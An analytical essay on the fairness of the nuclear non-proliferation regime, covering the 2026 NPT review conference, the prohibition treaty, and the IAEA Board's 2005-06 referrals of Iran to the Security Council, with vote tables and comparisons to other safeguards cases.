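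Each additional nuclear-armed state adds several pairs of states that could in principle end up in a nuclear crisis. Nine states form 36 pairs, and twenty would form 190. Most of these pairs, such as Britain and France, are harmless, but each new nuclear power brings its own enemies and its own chances of an accident. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Müller, in *Between Power and Justice* (2010), observes that far more states have started and then abandoned nuclear weapons activities than have become official nuclear-weapon states. The treaty does not explain all of this restraint, because American protection and the cost of a weapons programme also put governments off.

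Many non-nuclear states accept this reasoning. Graham and Shaw (1998) write that one reason for the treaty's 1995 extension was the belief that more nuclear powers would harm international security. Graham had led the American effort to secure the extension.

Singh objected that the safety is unevenly shared. NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia rely on American nuclear weapons to deter attacks on them, while India had two nuclear-armed neighbours and no protector. If deterrence works in the West, Singh asked, why would it not work in India? Singh overstated the reach of American protection by including all of the Americas because they belong to the Organization of American States, whose membership carries no nuclear guarantee. But the main objection holds, because Belgium gives up less security by renouncing the bomb than a country that faces a nuclear-armed rival alone does.

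Singh exposed an inconsistency in the nuclear powers' position, but that doesn't show that India's bomb made anyone safer. According to a reply in Himal, a South Asian magazine, India's relations with China and other neighbours had improved before the tests, and India itself had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". Pakistan tested its own weapons about two weeks after India did. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that, by SIPRI's account, probably had nuclear roles, although both governments took steps to avoid escalation.

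Ford's argument supports stopping a tenth state from getting the bomb, but it doesn't show that the existing nine have any particular right to keep theirs. If nuclear weapons are dangerous enough to make fairness trivial, they are dangerous in American and Russian hands too. Ford accepts that whether anyone should have them is a real moral question. To justify the upper tier on safety grounds, a defender would also have to argue that disarming is riskier than staying armed. That may be true while rivals distrust each other, but the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes have a strong interest in believing it.

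The nuclear-weapon states could also partly remedy the uneven protection, without dismantling any warheads, by making a binding promise never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. Existing promises are mostly political statements or protocols to regional treaties, often with exceptions. A universal promise would not stop a conventional attack, which matters to Iran. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a German site on international law, contrasted the military strikes on Iran, which is still a party to the treaty, with the response to North Korea's withdrawal in 2003, which was limited to sanctions.

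### New York, April and May 2026

All four parts of the defence came up at the NPT's eleventh review conference, which opened at UN headquarters on 27 April 2026. Speaking for the non-aligned parties, Uganda argued that non-proliferation gets its legitimacy from the larger goal of disarmament. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026) calls Article VI "neither optional nor conditional" and describes the modernisation of arsenals as a new arms race that violates it. The group asked for a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons in stages within a set time. Until then, it wanted binding promises not to use them against non-nuclear states, a policy of no first use, and regular, detailed reports from the five nuclear-weapon states.

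The group's claim about legitimacy goes too far, even by the group's own standards. The group also called on the four states outside the treaty to join "without any condition" as non-nuclear-weapon states. That demand makes sense only if stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is worthwhile before the five nuclear-weapon states disarm. A better complaint is that the five have not kept their side of the bargain, which is consistent with non-proliferation being good in itself.

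The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated an early draft and revised it four times, cutting it from thirteen pages to eight. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the revisions removed the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. They also removed or weakened references to the urgency of disarmament, no first use, a successor to New START and the growth of arsenals.

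These cuts were partly the joint work of the five, who agreed on little else. Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that they "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific disarmament commitments. The United States also tried to remove language supporting the test-ban treaty, but a large majority kept it.

Yet the conference collapsed mainly over a sentence ruling out an Iranian bomb for all time, not over disarmament. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward. Review conferences had also failed in 2015 and 2022, and Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three had never failed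 in a row before.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five nuclear-weapon states' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament. The edited draft is better evidence of that unwillingness than the lack of a final document. If Iran and the United States had settled their quarrel, the parties might well have adopted a text that required very little of the nuclear-weapon states. The United States said it would have accepted that text.

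The failure also deprived the non-nuclear states of a modest gain. The draft would have scheduled structured discussions of the five nuclear-weapon states' national reports at the next review conference, in 2031. The United States, with Japan's support, proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision, but Russia and China objected to splitting up the text.

### One rule for everyone

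Some non-nuclear states had already stopped waiting for the nuclear-armed states to disarm. On 7 July 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force on 22 January 2021. It bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, as well as hosting another country's. Unlike the NPT, it has no separate category for states that tested a nuclear weapon before a cut-off date. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its arsenal before joining, or join first and then destroy it on a set timetable, with verification. More than seventy states are parties.

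No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban. The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states and their allies give three reasons, as Baldus and colleagues summarise them: the ban is incompatible with the NPT, it undermines the NPT, and it will not work. Baldus and colleagues reject the first, since nothing in the ban requires a state to break an NPT obligation. They also regard the ban as a result of the split among the NPT's members, which existed long before 2017.

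The doubt about the ban's effectiveness is more serious. The ban lets its non-nuclear members keep their existing safeguards agreements, so a state without an Additional Protocol does not have to accept one. It also has no procedure for dealing with a state that cheats. Those gaps would matter more in a disarmed world, because a dozen hidden warheads would give a state much more power than they do now, when there are thousands. *Der Nukleare Nichtverbreitungsvertrag und der neue Kernwaffenverbotsvertrag* (Müller 2018) concludes that both camps overstate their case: the ban doesn't threaten the NPT, but it is too weak to govern a world without nuclear weapons.

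Better drafting would probably not have brought the nuclear powers into the ban. Pakistan keeps its weapons because of India, India partly because of China, China because of the United States, and the United States because of Russia and China. Whichever joined first would give up its deterrent while its rival kept one. They would have to negotiate reductions among themselves and carry them out together, and the ban cannot make them start.

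India's absence is especially awkward for Singh's argument. In 1998 Singh offered the world a choice between universal, non-discriminatory disarmament and equal security for all. The ban treats every state alike, but India took no part in negotiating it and has not joined. India says that disarmament needs proper verification and should be negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus. These reasons are respectable, but they are much like the ones the original five give, which suggests that a state's objections to the upper tier may weaken once it has the bomb.

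A single rule for all countries can work for other weapons. The chemical and biological weapons conventions apply the same ban to every party, and the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023. The great powers had decided that they could manage without chemical weapons, but none has yet decided the same about nuclear weapons.

### If the charge is right

If the critics are right that the five have not kept their side of the exchange, a non-nuclear state could respond by leaving the treaty. Withdrawal is allowed if "extraordinary events" threaten a country's supreme interests, and a government might argue that a renewed arms race qualifies. But the five would lose little, while the departing state's neighbours would lose its promise not to build the bomb and perhaps the inspections that go with it. Baldus and colleagues cite a proposal to "ditch" the NPT in favour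 of the prohibition treaty. States that joined the prohibition treaty would still have renounced the bomb, but any state that left the NPT without joining it would be free to build one.

Reform would rightly target the five nuclear-weapon states. Tannenwald's suggestions include ratifying the test ban, forgoing modernisation, promising no first use and giving nuclear weapons a smaller role in defence plans. None of these requires amending the NPT, so the fact that it is nearly impossible to amend is no excuse. They depend on the five states, though, and the 2026 drafts show how little those states were willing to promise even on paper.

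That leaves complying for safety's sake, which nearly every non-nuclear party does. Tannenwald argues that their complaints are more than "cheap talk", even though the treaty has lasted so long, because states act on them by refusing further duties, such as stricter inspections or limits on withdrawal. Brazil told a 2013 NPT meeting that parties should avoid adding to the imbalance between the two groups. But most states with comprehensive safeguards, including many non-aligned ones, have accepted an Additional Protocol, which allows stricter inspections. Tannenwald also concedes that economic and security interests explain some of the refusals.

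Refusing new duties while keeping old ones is a reasonable response to a broken bargain, as long as the refusal doesn't make a hidden weapons programme easier. If it does, much of the risk falls on the refusing state's neighbours, who did not break the bargain. Indonesia (2026) told the review conference that the NPT "remains indispensable", a day after Uganda set out the movement's grievances. New Zealand's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) calls the treaty "enormously successful" and credits the global safeguards system with building mutual confidence for more than five decades. Indonesia and New Zealand have also joined the prohibition treaty.

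## The 2005-06 decisions to report Iran

Iran accepted the full duties of a non-nuclear-weapon state, and in September 2005 the Board of Governors found that it had broken them. The following February the Board had the case reported to the Security Council. The head of Iran's delegation, Javad Vaidi, called the February resolution "politically motivated", according to DW's *IAEA Overwhelmingly Votes to Send Iran to UN Security Council* (2006). If the advanced states' regular seats produced these decisions, unequal voice on the Board led directly to unequal enforcement. Readers can use the record of how each state voted to check whether those seats did produce them.

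### Two routes to the Council

Under the IAEA Statute, the Board can take a case to the Security Council if it finds non-compliance (Article XII.C) or if the case raises a question of international peace and security (Article III.B.4). Article XII.C says the Board "shall" report non-compliance but sets no deadline.

Article III.B.4 does not require a breach. This matters because a state can correct a false declaration and then argue that its non-compliance is over, but the purpose of its hidden work is much harder to settle.

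The Board used both grounds in its September 2005 resolution. It found first that Iran's breaches "constitute non compliance in the context of Article XII.C", and then that Iran's history of concealment, and the resulting lack of confidence in its aims, had raised questions within the Council's competence (Acronym Institute, *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards*, 2005). The United States treated the two grounds separately in its speech after the February 2006 vote (Iran Watch, *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution*, 2006).

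The Security Council did not legally need any action by the IAEA before taking up Iran. Security Council Report (2006), a research organisation that follows the Council's work, noted that there was "no causal legal connection between IAEA actions and the Council agenda". Any member of the Council could have proposed a discussion. But a finding from the inspectors' own agency would carry more weight than an American accusation, especially three years after the invasion of Iraq.

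### Eighteen years of undeclared work

The inspectors' evidence went to the Council in February 2006 with a covering note from the UN Secretary-General. The file, *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2006), contains more than 200 pages of IAEA reports and resolutions.

Iran started work on centrifuges in 1985. Two years later it obtained drawings and sample parts from a clandestine network, and in the mid-1990s it received components for 500 centrifuges. The agency began asking questions in August 2002, after public reports of a secret site at Natanz. In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was building two enrichment plants there, the larger with room for more than 50,000 centrifuges.

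The construction was arguably legal, because the rules Iran then followed required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The clearer breaches involved nuclear material. In 1991 Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds without reporting them. It had fed uranium gas into centrifuges at a Tehran workshop in 1999 and 2002, and at first denied it. It had also told the agency in 1998 that some uranium was lost in processing, when its scientists had used it in secret experiments.

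Iran continued to conceal some of its work while inspectors were investigating. In early 2003 it kept them out of the workshop, then refused to let them take samples, moved the equipment and renovated part of the building. That October it promised a full account of its past work, but the account kept changing. For example, Iran said it had finished its plutonium experiments in 1993, but in 2005 it confirmed that it had processed plutonium solutions in 1995 and 1998.

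Director General Mohamed ElBaradei set out most of these failures in a November 2003 report. The Board deplored them but did not use the word "non-compliance", because doing so would have required it to report Iran to the Council. Britain, France and Germany (the EU-3) were trying to negotiate an end to Iran's enrichment programme and did not yet support American calls for a referral.

Iran had already promised to suspend some enrichment work, but its early suspensions fell short of what the agency expected. In November 2004 it agreed with the EU-3 to stop all enrichment-related activities, including the manufacture and import of centrifuge parts, while talks lasted. Inspectors sealed equipment to verify the suspension.

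On 8 August 2005 Iran restarted its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan. Conversion turns processed ore into the gas that centrifuges spin. Iran's safeguards agreement allowed conversion, and inspectors were monitoring the plant, but Iran had promised to suspend the work. Three days later the IAEA Board's resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) called on Iran to restore the suspension. Iran kept the plant running, and the EU-3 joined the United States in seeking a referral.

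### The resolution of 24 September 2005

The EU-3's first draft would have sent the case to the Security Council immediately. Russia and China wanted to keep it at the IAEA, and the draft proved too controversial to pass comfortably, according to Kerr's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*. The sponsors kept the finding of non-compliance but put off deciding the "timing and content" of the report to the Security Council until a later meeting. They also dropped a November deadline for ElBaradei's next report, which they feared would be a "deal breaker" for some members.

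The Board usually decides by consensus, but this time it voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions. Abstentions didn't count, so 12 votes in favor out of the 23 cast would have been enough to pass the resolution.

Malaysia, which spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) but had no seat on the Board, complained that the sponsors had ignored the movement's main concerns. South Africa's representative, Abdul Minty, called the Western states' handling of the matter "dangerous". Five members of the movement voted for the resolution, and four of the 12 states that abstained (Brazil, China, Mexico and Russia) were not members. Outlook India's *India Blinked*, which reports both remarks, mistakenly attributes all 12 abstentions to non-aligned states and therefore treats them as the movement's rejection of the resolution. An American official told Kerr it was "significant" that Venezuela was the only non-aligned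 member to vote no.

### The resolution of 4 February 2006

On 10 and 11 January 2006 Iran removed the agency's seals at Natanz and two other sites to resume centrifuge research. The EU-3 called a special meeting of the Board. On 30 January they reached a compromise with the United States, Russia and China, the Arms Control Association reported. The Board would ask ElBaradei to report the case to the Council, but the Council would not act until after the Board's March meeting.

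The next day Olli Heinonen, the head of the agency's safeguards department, briefed the Board in writing. Among papers from the supply network, inspectors had found a 15-page document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a step in making nuclear weapons. Iran said the network had supplied the document without being asked. Iran let the agency read and seal it but not copy it. Heinonen also reported that Iran was still giving inspectors the access its safeguards agreement required and was acting as if an Additional Protocol were in force. The briefing included no overall assessment.

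After the great powers agreed, the EU-3 bargained with the Board's non-aligned members, who feared that the resolution would antagonise Iran and limit their own nuclear options, according to Dawn. Varadarajan, in *The IAEA votes to refer Iran*, lists the changes these members obtained. One added that confidence-building measures such as suspension were "voluntary, and non legally binding". Another emphasised that the agency's own verification was continuing. A third replaced a statement that the agency lacked confidence in Iran's intentions with the vaguer "there is a lack of confidence". The text also repeated ElBaradei's description of Iran as "a special verification case", to make the case harder to use as a precedent against other states.

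Egypt, newly elected to the Board, insisted on a clause about a Middle East without nuclear weapons, which would have singled out Israel, and the vote moved from Friday to Saturday. The United States finally accepted a broader reference to "weapons of mass destruction". A diplomat told DW that this removed the exclusive focus on Israel, since other states in the region had chemical or biological programmes. The final clause, in the text published as RFE/RL's *Iran* (2006), says that solving the Iranian issue would contribute to "a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, including their means of delivery".

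A smaller change concerned the March meeting. In the draft extracts in Dawn's *IAEA statement on Iran*, ElBaradei was to report to the Board and "immediately to convey" the report to the Council. In the final version, he was to give the report to the Board "for its consideration" and only "thereafter" to the Council.

None of this removed the main instruction, to report Iran to the Council. The resolution passed by 27 to 3, with five abstentions. Its supporters interpreted it differently. China's ambassador said that it did not open the way to punishment, while the American ambassador, Gregory Schulte, emphasised that it incorporated the finding of non-compliance.

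### The votes by seat

The table combines the state-by-state tallies in Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005) and *IAEA* (2006) with the IAEA's lists of designated members for those two years. NAM members are in italics.

| | Designated seats | Elected seats |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005: for (22) | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, *India*, Japan, Netherlands, United Kingdom, United States | Argentina, Belgium, *Ecuador*, *Ghana*, Hungary, Italy, *Peru*, Poland, Portugal, *Singapore*, Slovakia, South Korea, Sweden |
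| Against (1) | None | *Venezuela* |
| Abstained (12) | Brazil, China, Russia, *South Africa* | *Algeria*, Mexico, *Nigeria*, *Pakistan*, *Sri Lanka*, *Tunisia*, *Vietnam*, *Yemen* |
| February 2006: for (27) | Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, *India*, Japan, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Argentina, *Colombia*, *Ecuador*, *Egypt*, *Ghana*, Greece, Norway, Portugal, *Singapore*, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Korea, *Sri Lanka*, Sweden, *Yemen* |
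| Against (3) | None | *Cuba*, *Syria*, *Venezuela* |
| Abstained (5) | *South Africa* | *Algeria*, *Belarus*, *Indonesia*, *Libya* |

Designated members supported the resolutions at somewhat higher rates than elected members. Nine of the 13 designated members voted for the first resolution, as did 13 of the 22 elected members. In February, 12 designated members and 15 elected members voted in favor. Only elected members voted against either resolution.

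The elected members alone would have passed both resolutions, by 13 to 1 and 15 to 3. Even if every elected state that abstained had voted no, the resolutions would have passed by 13 to 9 and 15 to 7.

The elected seats are not evenly shared either. Western Europe had four of them, as many as the much larger African area, and all four Western European members voted for both resolutions. If African states that voted no had held those four seats instead, the elected members would still have passed the resolutions, by 9 to 5 and 11 to 7.

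The designated seats would have been decisive only if every member of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) had voted no. The last two rows below show that case, with all other members voting as they actually did.

| | September 2005 | February 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual vote | 22–1, passed | 27–3, passed |
| Elected members only | 13–1, passes | 15–3, passes |
| Elected members only, abstainers vote no | 13–9, passes | 15–7, passes |
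| Whole Board, NAM members all vote no | 17–14, passes | 19–16, passes |
| Elected members only, NAM members all vote no | 9–12, fails | 8–14, fails |

The designated seats could therefore have overridden a united non-aligned bloc, but the NAM members on the Board were divided. In September 2005, five voted for the resolution, one voted against and eight abstained. In February 2006, eight voted for, three voted against and five abstained. Rajiv (2012) notes that members such as India and Egypt continued to take positions on Iran that departed from the movement's declarations.

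The increase from 22 votes to 27 came from five states that sat on the Board for both votes and moved from abstaining to voting in favour: Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen. The annual change of Board members had no net effect on the number of yes votes. Ten states left the Board between the two votes and ten joined, but five of those leaving had voted yes in September and five of the newcomers voted yes in February.

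### Bargains outside the boardroom

Subtracting the designated states' votes does not remove their influence. Three of them, Britain, France and Germany (the EU-3), wrote both drafts, and without the EU-3 and the United States there might have been no resolution to vote on. Elected members may also have voted as they did because a powerful government asked them to. Varadarajan, a journalist at the Indian newspaper *The Hindu*, believed this had happened widely. In an interview in *More on Rademaker, India and Iran* (Varadarajan 2007), he recalled European officials who privately doubted American policy but said their government could not resist the pressure. He named neither the officials nor their country.

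The agreement of 30 January is stronger evidence of unequal influence. Six governments settled the main terms before the other 29 members of the Board met to consider them. Their agreement probably mattered because of their roles outside the Board, not because all six held designated seats. Germany was there as one of Iran's negotiating partners, and the other five had vetoes on the Security Council. Russia and China influenced the Board mostly through their Security Council seats. They would have lost a Board vote even if both had voted no, but reporting Iran would have achieved little if they were going to block any action by the Council.

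Egypt's success is a partial counterexample. The sponsors would have won by 26 to 4 without its vote, but they wanted a large majority that included prominent developing countries, so Egypt could ask for a concession in return. It got one preambular clause, which imposed no obligations.

### The pressure on India

India's vote is the best-documented case of pressure. On 18 July 2005 President Bush had offered India civilian nuclear cooperation, which began the process that led to its trade exemption in 2008. Congress first had to change American law, which gave its members a strong bargaining position. Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat on the House International Relations Committee, warned India in early September that support for the deal depended on its position on Iran. According to Dawn, Lantos told colleagues after the vote that India had found it "more important to maintain its relationship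 with us than accommodate the Ayatollahs".

The pressure became more public before the February vote. In an interview on 25 January 2006, the American ambassador in Delhi, David Mulford, said that if India did not vote against Iran, the effect in Congress would be "devastating" and the nuclear deal would "die" (quoted in Bhaskar, *Belling the nuclear cat*). Under Secretary of State Nicholas Burns then tried to soften the warning, telling reporters that India was a sovereign country and would act in its own national interest (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2006).

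Stephen Rademaker, a former official who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of both votes, went further than Mulford. At a defence institute in Delhi on 15 February 2007, he cited the votes as examples of India's changing attitude to proliferation and added, according to Varadarajan, "I am the first person to admit that the votes were coerced". Rademaker said that warnings from members of Congress had played a decisive part.

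The American embassy replied that Rademaker no longer worked for the government and that the quoted statements were "inaccurate". *The Hindu* stood by its report, saying that about 20 people had attended and that Varadarajan had taken detailed notes. *Americans disown Rademaker* (Varadarajan 2007) contains both statements. Robert Blackwill, a former ambassador to India, also said that Rademaker had been misquoted, but he was hardly a neutral witness, since both men worked for a Washington lobbying firm that India had hired. Varadarajan himself strongly opposed India's votes. No recording seems to have surfaced, but Varadarajan says that Rademaker never complained of being misquoted.

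India's explanation of its September vote is stronger evidence because it does not depend on anyone's memory of a talk. Its ambassador told the Board that finding Iran non-compliant under Article XII.C was "not justified" and that it would be inaccurate to call the situation a threat to international peace and security. India then voted for a resolution that made the finding. Rediff reported that India's ambassador in Washington later described this as a vote to keep the issue within the IAEA. India could have acted consistently with its own legal view by abstaining, as twelve other states did.

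In February, India's foreign ministry gave a better explanation. It called the resolution "well-balanced" and cited the amendments that non-aligned states had won and the six weeks left for diplomacy, including a Russian offer to enrich uranium jointly with Iran. But the six weeks came from the agreement among the great powers and did not depend on India's vote.

India may also have had reasons unrelated to Washington. Much of Iran's centrifuge technology came from the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer, and India did not want another nuclear-armed state in its region. When the government raised security in Parliament, one member replied that Pakistan, China and Israel already had nuclear weapons, and asked why India had not abstained (Parliament of India).

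There is therefore no serious doubt that the United States pressured India, and the pressure probably changed India's vote. "Coerced" may be too strong, since the United States was threatening to withhold a favour that India had not yet received. Even if India had voted no both times, the resolutions would still have passed, by 21 to 2 and 26 to 4.

### Late, or unfounded?

Critics made two complaints about the finding of non-compliance. The first was that its timing suggested bad faith. ElBaradei had described the breaches in November 2003, but the Board waited 22 months to formally call them non-compliance. By then Iran had corrected many of them, and the September resolution itself acknowledged "good progress". The immediate cause of the finding was the restart at Isfahan, which did not violate the safeguards agreement. The Board therefore appeared to be using old breaches to punish Iran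 for a lawful act.

That is a fair description of the politics, but Article XII.C refers to non-compliance that the Board finds "to have occurred", so legally, correcting a breach does not erase it. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department until 2005, has argued that the Board should have made the finding in 2003 and that waiting set a bad precedent. On this view, the delay was a favour to Iran, granted so that the EU-3 could negotiate. Some of the failures were also recent. In March 2005 Goldschmidt told the Board that Iran had been late in reporting a tunnel at Isfahan, which it had begun in September 2004, nearly a year after promising full disclosure.

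Goldschmidt's answer is a stronger defense of the finding than of the Board. If non-compliance obliges the Board to report, the EU-3 and their partners chose to suspend that obligation while Iran cooperated and apply it when Iran stopped, which gave them a threat they could use when they wanted. South Korea voted for both resolutions. In 2004, the Board had dealt with South Korea's own undeclared experiments without finding it non-compliant.

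The other complaint was that the Board had no grounds for its finding. Varadarajan called both votes *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the Board's legal powers. Supporters of this view could note that the agency had accounted for all of Iran's declared nuclear material and had not shown that any of it went to weapons. But Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material that its agreement covered, and the Board does not need proof of diversion to report a state.

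The critics had a stronger objection to the part of the resolution noting that the agency could not yet rule out undeclared material or activities in Iran. The agency could not rule them out in most other states with safeguards agreements either, and the Board did not report those states. Iran stood out because of its record of concealment, so the case against it has to rest on that record.

Iran's supporters offered an excuse for the concealment. According to a report in the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel*, quoted by Varadarajan, the United States intervened in 1983 to stop the IAEA from helping Iran produce uranium dioxide and uranium hexafluoride. It later persuaded Argentina and China to abandon similar projects. Iran could reasonably fear that the United States would block anything it tried to buy openly. That fear explains why Iran hid its suppliers, but not why it gave inspectors false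 accounts of its uranium, which it had to report to the IAEA regardless of what the United States did.

India's other objection, about threats to peace, was to a claim the resolution did not make. The resolution said only that Iran's programme had raised questions within the competence of the Security Council, as the body responsible for peace, and not that the programme was itself a threat. Article III.B.4 requires no more than that, so the Board would have had a legal route to the Council even if it had been wrong about non-compliance.

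### Voluntary steps that the Board required

The demands on Iran are harder to defend. The February resolution deemed it "necessary" for Iran to take five steps:

- suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing activity, including research
- reconsider building a heavy-water reactor, a type well suited to producing plutonium
- ratify the Additional Protocol and apply it in full
- act in accordance with the protocol until then
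- give inspectors access to people, documents and some military workshops beyond what either agreement required

Iran's safeguards agreement did not oblige it to do any of these things. In the resolution, the Board called confidence-building measures "voluntary, and non legally binding", but asked ElBaradei to tell the Security Council that the steps "are required of Iran by the Board". Iran's foreign ministry had already rejected similar requests as "extralegal demands" (*Statement by the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs on IAEA Resolution*, Iran Watch). South Africa worried about what such demands would mean for the rights of other states without nuclear weapons.

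India voted in 2006 to tell Iran that it should ratify a protocol, but it had once made Iran's argument itself. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, the Security Council prepared a resolution urging it to join the NPT. India's ambassador to the UN protested that urging a state to join a treaty "without delay and without conditions" was "tantamount to coercion".

The best defence distinguishes between the steps. ElBaradei had told the Board that extra access was a "prerequisite" for reconstructing the history of Iran's programme. Ordinary inspections check declarations, and Iran had made false ones for years, so asking for procurement records and interviews was a proportionate remedy. In January 2006, for example, Iran produced papers on equipment that could be used for enrichment but refused to let inspectors interview the professor who, it said, had wanted the equipment for a university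 laboratory.

Stopping enrichment was meant to delay Iran's ability to make material for a bomb while confidence was low, but it would not have told inspectors much about the past. The delay was a sensible aim of security policy, but the Board had no power to impose it. The Board could only ask Iran to stop and tell the Security Council that it had asked. The word "required" obscured that limit, probably on purpose. A State Department official told the Arms Control Association that American officials planned to have the Council make the demands legally binding if Iran refused.

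### What the Security Council did

Reporting Iran immediately reduced what inspectors could see. Iran stopped following the Additional Protocol, and by 12 February the agency had removed the cameras and seals that the safeguards agreement did not require. On 11 February Iran fed uranium gas into a single centrifuge, and four days later into a linked group of ten.

In March 2006 the Council issued a statement calling on Iran to take the steps the Board had set out. On 31 July it adopted resolution 1696, which made suspending enrichment a legal obligation; only Qatar voted against. Iran continued to enrich. On 23 December the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1737, which imposed the first sanctions. It banned the supply of certain nuclear and missile technology to Iran and froze the assets of people and companies linked to the programmes. The American delegate noted that the resolution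 came under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind states without their consent (Iran Watch, *Statements by National Governments*, 2006). The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and heavy-water work but only called on it to ratify the Additional Protocol.

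## Are like cases treated alike?

The Board had good evidence against Iran in 2005, but it could still have been unfair if it had excused other states for the same conduct. Similarly, police who stop only drivers from one town are unfair even if every speeding ticket they issue is accurate.

Enforcement is even-handed if the Board's response depends on the breach and on what the state does about it, and would be the same if the state had different allies. To show uneven enforcement, a critic needs at least two cases with similar breaches but different outcomes and no technical reason for the difference. Technical reasons include the amount and type of material, how long the state hid it, signs of weapons work, and whether inspectors could reconstruct what had happened.

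Article XII.C of the Statute contains no such list. It sets no minimum quantity and makes no exception for states that admit violations, so the Board has developed its practice case by case.

### Four cases, 2004 to 2011

| Case | What the state had not declared | Period | Cooperation | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, March 2004 | Imported uranium, conversion work and a centrifuge programme | Early 1980s to 2003 | Full, once Libya gave up the programme | Found non-compliance without a vote; reported it "for information purposes only" |
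| South Korea, November 2004 | About 0.2 g of laser-enriched uranium, 0.7 g of plutonium, some uranium metal | Experiments between 1979 and 2000 | Disclosed the laser work itself, after earlier refusing visits to the laboratory | Expressed "serious concern" through its chair; no finding |
| Egypt, March 2005 | About 67 kg of a uranium compound, smaller amounts of other material, irradiation experiments | 1980s to 2003 | Gave access and corrected its records when inspectors asked | Discussed the failures; no finding |
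| Syria, June 2011 | A building that was "very likely" a reactor | About 2001 to 2007 | Allowed one visit to the site, then refused | Found non-compliance and reported it, by 17 to 6 with 11 abstentions |

Libya had bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the same network that supplied Iran. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, it announced that it would give everything up. The Board recorded the breach, praised Libya's cooperation and sent the case to the Security Council. The Council welcomed Libya's decision and imposed no penalty.

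South Korea's experiments were tiny by comparison. Its plutonium was less than a ten-thousandth of the agency's significant quantity of eight kilograms. But its scientists had used lasers to enrich some uranium to 77 per cent, far above what a power reactor needs. South Korea disclosed the laser work in 2004 because the Additional Protocol it had just brought into force required it to.

Inspectors learned of Egypt's work partly from papers that Egyptian scientists had published. They found no enrichment and no separated plutonium.

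Syria is the only one of the four that kept inspectors out to the end. Israel bombed the building at Dair Alzour, in the eastern desert, in September 2007, and Syria then cleared the site. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles. After three years without another visit, the Board found Syria in noncompliance and reported the case to the Security Council in a single resolution, which Russia and China voted against. The Security Council discussed Syria but took no action.

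### Cooperation or alliances?

Differences in concealment and cooperation can explain all four outcomes. South Korea and Egypt had small amounts of material and helped inspectors account for it. Libya had a weapons programme but surrendered it, so the Board recorded the breach and asked for no punishment. Syria had apparently built a reactor and then obstructed the investigation. Rewarding cooperation also makes sense, because a government that expects the same treatment whether or not it cooperates has little reason to confess.

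Alliances can explain these outcomes too. South Korea hosts American troops, Egypt receives more than a billion dollars a year in American military aid, and Libya was repairing its relations with the United States and Britain. Syria was close to Iran and Russia. The effects of cooperation and alliances are hard to separate because the states that cooperated were also the ones on good terms with the United States. An American ally that shut inspectors out for years would help separate them, but none of the four fits that description.

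Romania's case offers a limited comparison. In 1992 its new government told the agency that its communist predecessor had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The Board treated this as non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council for information. South Korea had separated about seven times as much, had also enriched uranium, and had at first refused inspectors' visits, yet the Board made no finding of non-compliance. The outcomes differed because Romania was happy to have the old regime's conduct on record while South Korea campaigned hard to avoid such a finding, not for a technical reason.

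South Korea is therefore the best evidence of uneven enforcement among these cases. Goldschmidt, the agency's former head of safeguards, later criticised the Board for not finding either South Korea or Egypt in non-compliance. The Board could have treated both as it had just treated Libya, by finding non-compliance, praising the cooperation and reporting the case for information. Cooperation is a good reason for milder consequences, but it doesn't change whether a breach took place.

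South Korea avoided little more than the label of noncompliance, since nobody seriously proposed sanctions over less than a gram of plutonium. But the label matters to other states. A government that has been through the full procedure can point out that South Korea was let off, and the Board has no written standard it can cite in reply.

The Board can also judge only the cases that reach it. The agency relies partly on intelligence from member states, and the United States and Israel have more intelligence about their adversaries than about their friends, and more reason to share it. The United States gave inspectors intelligence on the Syrian reactor in 2008. Even an impartial Board would hear more about Syria than about a friend of the United States with an equally well-hidden programme.

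### The finding of June 2025

After 2006, the Board did not find Iran in non-compliance again until 12 June 2025, though published accounts disagree about the date. The Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026, while IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) refers to findings in both 2025 and 2026.

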